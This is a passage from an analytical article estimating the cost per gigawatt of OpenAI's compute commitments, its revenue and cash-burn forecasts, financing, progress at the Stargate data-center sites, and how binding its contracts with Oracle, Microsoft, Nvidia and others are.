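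- If Oracle opens the 4.5 GW gradually over the first two years, OpenAI gets about 18 gigawatt-years instead of 22.5, and pays $16.7 billion for each.
- If the 4.5 GW is facility power, and that is 1.4 times IT power, the price is $18.7 billion per gigawatt-year of IT power.
- Oracle's contracts with OpenAI had grown to 6 GW by September 2026, according to 鲍 and 张. If the $300 billion covered all 6 GW, the price would be $10 billion, though the extra capacity probably has its own price.

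For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 GW of IT power, grid electricity and GB200 servers would cost its owner, a large American cloud company, $8.5 billion a year. Epoch's model converts each up-front cost into equal yearly payments that repay the money with a normal return to investors. Each year's payment is 24% of the up-front cost for servers and networking, and 13% for buildings, which last longer.

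Epoch AI's standard rates come close to reproducing the result. The $26 billion for servers and networking works out to $6.2 billion a year, and the $12 billion for construction to $1.6 billion. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment uses 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and losses add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $8.4 billion a year. Using Bernstein's electricity estimate, which is about twice as high, would add less than a tenth to that total.

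Oracle's rent of $13.3 billion a year is $4.8 billion above the modelled cost, but that margin shrinks quickly with newer chips. The same method gives a cost of about $10.2 billion a year using Foxconn's figures for Vera Rubin, and $12.8 billion using Huang's, which put $40 billion into Nvidia equipment and $20 billion into everything else. Huang's figures leave Oracle almost nothing beyond a normal return. The cost depends just as much on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI's own estimate rises to about $13 billion a year if servers last only three years, and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

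Huang's price for renting a gigawatt is far higher, at $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that this price matches deals lasting three to six months, while contracts of five years or more cost between a quarter and just under half as much, or $10 billion to nearly $20 billion per gigawatt-year. Most of the estimates for Oracle fall in that range. Short contracts cost more because the customer can leave within months and the owner then has to find another. At Huang's price, renting 30 GW would cost $1.2 trillion a year, nearly as much as Altman's total for eight years.

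### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion to $856 billion

OpenAI's published and leaked spending figures for 2026 cover shorter periods than Altman's total, and they don't all count the same things.

| Date | Amount | Period | What it counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Commitments | $175 billion |
| Feb 2026 | about $600 billion | To 2030 | Computing | $120 billion |
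| July 2026, press reports | about $750 billion | To 2030 | Computing | $150 billion |
| July 2026, presentation | about $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Computing and infrastructure | $171 billion |

(The averages for the two targets "to 2030" assume five years, 2026 to 2030.)

The February target is less than half of the $1.4 trillion, but it is about what the original plan would have spent in its first five years if capacity grew steadily. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, recalls that OpenAI presented the target to investors as a moderation. The target leaves out the last three years of the original plan, which are the most expensive if capacity keeps growing. Suppose OpenAI's capacity rises steadily from 2.4 GW to 30 GW over eight years and its spending rises in proportion. It would use about 130 gigawatt-years in all, but only 55 in the first five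 years. Those five years would take 42.5% of the $1.4 trillion, or $595 billion.

The July figures do show a rise, though its size is unclear. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, puts it at 25%. The July presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal gives $856 billion, 43% above the February target, but Stan warns that "infrastructure" may be a wider category than "compute". Reports in September still put OpenAI's forecast at $750 billion, so the $856 billion is probably not just an update of that forecast, which supports Stan's warning. Parekh gives the earlier forecast as $665 billion instead of $600 billion, which would make the rise only 13%. Dina reports the same $665 billion as purchase commitments, so the reports may have confused a forecast with a total of contracts.

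A faster schedule could explain the rise without any increase in price. If capacity grows steadily from 2.4 GW to 30 GW by the end of 2030, the date OpenAI gave investors in April, it would total 81 gigawatt-years over the five years. At $856 billion, that is $10.6 billion per gigawatt-year, compared with $10.8 billion for the original $1.4 trillion over 130 gigawatt-years. Both figures lie between Epoch AI's modelled cost and Oracle's rent, so Altman's total could also be eight years of payments instead of the cost of building 30 GW. These figures assume steady growth. If most of the capacity arrives late in the period, OpenAI would get fewer gigawatt-years for the same money, and each would cost more.

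### A gigawatt a week

In the October livestream, Altman also described an aspiration to build an "infrastructure factory" that would add 1 GW of capacity every week at about $20 billion per GW, or roughly $1 trillion a year. Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream* quotes him as saying "we're not committed to this yet" and reports that he hoped to bring the cost down to $20 billion "over that five-year lifecycle of that equipment". Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan* (2025), citing Reuters, puts the current capital cost at more than $40 billion per GW and reports that Altman thought it could halve, without explaining how.

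Chips would have to become much cheaper. If the $20 billion is capital cost per GW of IT power, Epoch AI's $12 billion for construction leaves $8 billion for servers and networking. Those now cost about $26 billion per GW for Blackwell and up to $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so their price would have to fall by 70–80%. The required drop is about the same if the $20 billion instead covers five years of ownership. Building payments and electricity would take about $11 billion over the five years, and the remaining $9 billion would pay for slightly less than $8 billion of hardware.

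Lower chipmaker profits alone would not bring the cost down to Altman's aim of $20 billion per GW. Nvidia spends about $10 billion to supply $40 billion of equipment, so even if it sold at cost, a gigawatt would cost $22 billion including the site. Cheaper manufacturing or buildings would have to save the other $2 billion. The aim is much easier to reach if Altman meant facility power. His figure would then equal $28 billion per GW of IT power, which leaves $16 billion for hardware after the site, and a chipmaker with Nvidia's costs could keep a gross margin of nearly 40%.

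The price of a gigawatt has risen since Altman spoke, with Huang's estimate going up to $60 billion. But the cost of a unit of computing has kept falling, by 25% to 40% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin. If it kept falling at that rate, the computing in a $47 billion gigawatt would cost $20 billion after two or three more chip generations. OpenAI might then meet its $20 billion goal for that amount of computing while still paying far more than $20 billion per gigawatt.

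OpenAI's longer-term ambitions depend heavily on the price it pays per gigawatt. Altman has set staff a target of 250 GW within about eight years. The Information estimated that this would cost $12.5 trillion, using $50 billion per GW. At $20 billion per GW, it would cost $5 trillion. Building 250 GW at one gigawatt a week would take nearly five years. In early 2026, OpenAI was securing new American capacity at about a quarter of that pace, and most of those sites had yet to be built.

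## Judging whether the money and the capacity can be found

OpenAI could fall short of 30 GW if it runs out of money or its partners can't build fast enough. Its plans look feasible on both counts until about 2028. The serious doubts are about 2029 and 2030, when most of the capacity would have to open and OpenAI would need several times its current revenue to pay for it.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

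"OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments," Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told the Financial Times in October 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at that time had about $12 billion in annual revenue, had raised about $47 billion in venture capital in total, and had signed deals worth roughly $1 trillion. Altman responded to such doubts by saying that revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

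OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since then, and so have its costs. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) puts 2025 revenue at $13 billion, ahead of OpenAI's $10 billion target, and spending at $34 billion. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, and the presentation it prepared in July projects $350 billion for 2030, which requires growth of nearly 80% a year for four years. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives a forecast of $105 billion for 2027. The plan therefore depends most heavily on 2027, when revenue would have to roughly triple.

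| Year | Revenue | Growth | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | – | – |
| 2026, expected | $35 billion | 170% | $45 billion |
| 2027, forecast | $105 billion | 200% | $40 billion |
| 2028–2030, forecast | rising to $350 billion | about 49% a year | about $193 billion in total |

(Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending, including capital spending, exceeds the cash its business brings in. The last row subtracts the figures for 2026 and 2027 from the $278 billion that OpenAI projected in July for 2026–2030.)

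The forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 already looks difficult to meet. OpenAI's annualized revenue, or a year's sales at the current rate, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). It had barely moved since September and was nearly 20% below internal expectations. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would have to end 2027 at an annual rate of about $160 billion if sales grow by the same dollar amount each month, or $190 billion if they grow by the same percentage. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, has pointed to ChatGPT's free users, whom OpenAI can show ads, as a source of new revenue.

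Cash burn is also running ahead of plan. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts 2026 burn at $45 billion, about 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast of $25 billion. The July projection of $278 billion was down from the $305 billion OpenAI projected in May. But if the July plan still assumed $25 billion for 2026, the extra $20 billion alone would raise the total to $298 billion.

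Even so, OpenAI still has to raise less than these totals. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If all of that is cash it can spend, and it burns $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026, then under the July projection it would burn about $248 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030 and need roughly $120 billion of new money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round earlier in 2026. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it now wants, raising another $120 billion would give new investors less than a tenth of the company.

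Investors have that much money, but they may not want to put it into OpenAI. Anthropic, its main rival, raised about $118 billion in November from its stock market listing and a private sale of shares. OpenAI is still struggling to close a $20 billion round, after cutting the target from $30 billion and the valuation from $1.4 trillion. Dina gives one likely reason: OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI may list its own shares in 2027, but two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept a lower valuation.

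The $120 billion estimate also assumes that revenue meets OpenAI's plan. Revenue is now running 20% below plan. If that shortfall continued every year from 2027 to 2030, OpenAI would take in about $170 billion less and would have to raise more than twice as much money unless it cut costs. Luria's objection is most convincing in this case, because OpenAI would be asking investors for much more money while missing its targets.

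The rental prices estimated earlier can be used to estimate how much revenue OpenAI would need to pay for 30 GW. If its capacity grows steadily to 30 GW by the end of 2030, it will have about 27 GW on average during that year. That capacity would cost $230 billion for the year at Epoch AI's modelled cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year, or $360 billion at Oracle's rent of $13.3 billion. Either way, OpenAI would need at least the "hundreds of billions" in revenue that Altman described. Its projected revenue of $350 billion would leave $120 billion for staff, marketing and other expenses at the lower price, but would fall $10 billion short of the computing bill at the higher one.

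### Who carries the debt

Stan explains that partners pay for much of the construction, and their spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash flow. OpenAI's projected burn could therefore fall from May to July even though its planned spending on computing and infrastructure had risen to $856 billion, well above February's target.

If OpenAI built a gigawatt of capacity for $50 billion, all of that would count as cash burn before the site earned anything. If Oracle built it instead, Oracle would have to find the $50 billion. OpenAI's burn would rise only once the site opened, by the rent of about $13 billion a year less whatever the capacity earned. Oracle would need nearly four years of rent to recover the $50 billion, even before paying for electricity and interest. If OpenAI stopped paying after two years, Oracle would have received about $27 billion and would own a site with two-year-old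 chips.

The largest technology companies have less spare cash than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once that happens, they have to borrow or use savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to leading AI companies expanding their computing capacity. It based this on a case study of Anthropic, so the conclusion is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which loses far more money and has no rating from the major credit agencies. Lenders charge unrated companies more, which is why SB Energy's Ohio campus needed a guarantee from Nvidia.

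Partners could also lose access to money when OpenAI needs them most. AI stocks fell in October after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), quoting the Guardian, reports another fall in December. If bad news about OpenAI lowers its suppliers' share prices and makes their lenders nervous, moving the debt to partners protects OpenAI less than its cash-flow forecast implies.

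### Progress at the Stargate sites

The best public evidence on construction comes from Epoch AI, which checks companies' announcements against satellite images, building permits and regulatory filings. Its researchers look for cleared land, steel frames, roofs and cooling equipment, and estimate a building's power from the size of its cooling system. Cooling capacity can be as little as half the estimate or as much as double it, depending on fan speed, but Epoch AI found its estimates nearly exact in the two cases where it knew the true figure.

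In April 2026 Epoch AI found active development at all seven US Stargate sites, with more than 9 GW of facility power planned and 0.6 GW operating at Abilene. Six days later it cut the Abilene figure to about 0.3 GW because Oracle had posted that only 200 MW was operating. Two buildings that looked complete in satellite images were not yet running. Epoch AI now estimates that they opened in late May, about five weeks after it first counted them as operating. Satellite images are more reliable evidence of finished buildings than of working servers.

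Abilene has since grown quickly. On 10 September, Oracle reported delivering six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the full site at 824 MW of IT power from 1 November, which would make it the world's third-largest AI data center by power. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI estimated one from how long an earlier building took to open after reaching the same stage.

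None of the other sites had opened when Epoch AI last updated its information on them, between April and September. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* covers SoftBank's site in Milam County, Texas. Oracle will own the chips at the sites described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

| Site | Planned IT power | Planned facility power | Status | Projected completion |
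|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.82 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.62 GW of IT power delivered, the rest probably open | Nov 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1.40 GW | 2.0 GW | Under construction | Nov 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | – | 2.2 GW | Under construction | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 0.86 GW | 1.2 GW | Under construction | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 0.99 GW | 1.4 GW | Under construction | Late 2028 |
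| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0.90 GW | 1.3 GW | Under construction | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | – | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared | Unknown |

The six large sites, usually reported as 9 GW, will have about 6.5 GW of IT power if New Mexico's facility power is 1.4 times its IT power. At that size, they would cost about $300–375 billion, assuming $47–60 billion per GW for the five sites likely to use Vera Rubin or later chips and Epoch AI's figure of $31 billion for Abilene. Stargate's $500 billion should therefore be enough for them.

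The schedule for these sites is demanding, but Abilene provides a precedent. Its first building opened about 16 months after workers began clearing the land, and the other seven followed over 13 months. Epoch AI expects Shackelford's first building to take 24 months and the other nine to follow over 15 months. Shackelford would then open only slightly more buildings per month than Abilene did, although each building is about a third larger. Epoch AI also allows six months between the construction date in state filings and full operation. Keeping similar schedules at four other developments at the same time will be harder, because they will compete for electricians, cooling equipment and chips.

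If all seven sites were finished by the end of 2028, OpenAI would have about 11 GW of facility power, including the capacity it was already using elsewhere in 2025. To reach 30 GW, it would need another 19 GW from cloud companies, or from new campuses opening mostly in 2029 and 2030. For comparison, the 99 large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks around the world have a combined facility power of 20.4 GW.

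SpaceX, which owns the world's largest known AI data center, is the main example of a company trying to build that fast. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that SpaceX has 3.6 GW under construction and hopes to add about 13 GW in 2027. They consider this possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW. If SpaceX succeeds, 19 GW in two years will look much less extreme. But only a small part of SpaceX's planned capacity is running so far, and its success would also increase competition for the equipment OpenAI's partners need.

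### Power, chips and local opposition

On-site gas plants raise the cost of a Stargate site, but they let its developer avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take years. The Shackelford and New Mexico sites will run on microgrids, which are small private power networks. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the power, and the project will pay for battery storage.

A shortage of chips could also delay the sites. Nvidia expects supply to stay short through its fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, before most of the Stargate buildings open. In December 2026, however, The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were raising doubts about demand for Nvidia's chips. Both could be true if customers want only the newest chips, or if they have no powered buildings to put servers in. Falling rents would help OpenAI when it signs new contracts but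 hurt the owners of existing data centers, who would find it harder to replace OpenAI with a tenant paying the same price.

Local opposition has slowed Stargate but not stopped it. Lordstown has banned future data centers. In Saline Township, the project went ahead only after the developer sued over local zoning rules and settled, according to TechRepublic's *Michigan Secures ‘The Largest Economic Project in History’ From OpenAI, Oracle*. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center* mentions a new moratorium on data-center approvals in Texas. Such rules matter more for the sites OpenAI still has to find than for those already under construction.

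Finding new sites will probably get harder. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. It also cites Pew surveys in which the share who think data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. Opposition doesn't always stop a project, though. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* found in November that many very large sites were still going ahead.

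### How binding the commitments are

Only about half of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion total matches signed contracts, and OpenAI has already changed some of its plans. Sceptics who argue that it can't pay $1.4 trillion are assuming that it will owe the full amount.

| Commitment | How firm it is | Room for change |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, $688 billion | Signed contracts | Cancellation terms undisclosed |
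| CoreWeave and Cerebras, $42.4 billion | Signed contracts | OpenAI can cancel part |
| Ohio campus, 8 GW of IT power | Signed 20-year lease | Rent starts only as capacity opens |
| AMD, 6 GW | Signed agreement | OpenAI earns fewer warrants if it buys less; other penalties undisclosed |
| Broadcom, 10 GW | Announced agreement | Financial terms undisclosed |
| Nvidia, 10 GW | Letter of intent | A $30 billion investment replaced the planned $100 billion |
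| Abilene expansion, 0.9 GW | Plan | OpenAI dropped it |

The Abilene expansion is the clearest case of OpenAI changing its mind about a site. OpenAI had planned to enlarge the campus from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. The developer, Crusoe, then found another large customer in Microsoft for the adjacent 900 MW, which supports Nvidia's argument that it could replace OpenAI in Ohio. But computing was scarce at the time, so the case doesn't show whether a replacement could be found if demand fell generally.

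Delays can also make the plan more affordable. Where rent starts only when a building opens, as in Ohio, late construction postpones the bill. It may also postpone revenue if OpenAI has customers it can't serve without the extra capacity. A delay therefore helps most when sales are weak, and OpenAI's sales have been flat since September.

OpenAI's freedom to cancel protects it but puts its partners at risk. Oracle can borrow cheaply against OpenAI's contract only if lenders believe that OpenAI has to pay. An easy exit would make Oracle's debt riskier, while a binding contract would protect Oracle's lenders only until OpenAI runs out of money. Supporters of the plan can't count the same contract as firm future revenue for Oracle and as a flexible cost for OpenAI.

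A smaller plan would be much easier to afford. If OpenAI kept only the Stargate sites now under way and the roughly 2 GW it was already using elsewhere, it would have almost 9 GW, costing about $75–115 billion a year at the same rental prices. That is more than today's annualized revenue of $50 billion, but OpenAI would not owe the full amount until 2029. If it reached its 2027 revenue forecast of $105 billion two years late, it could cover most or all of its computing costs, but would still need investors' money for much of its other spending.
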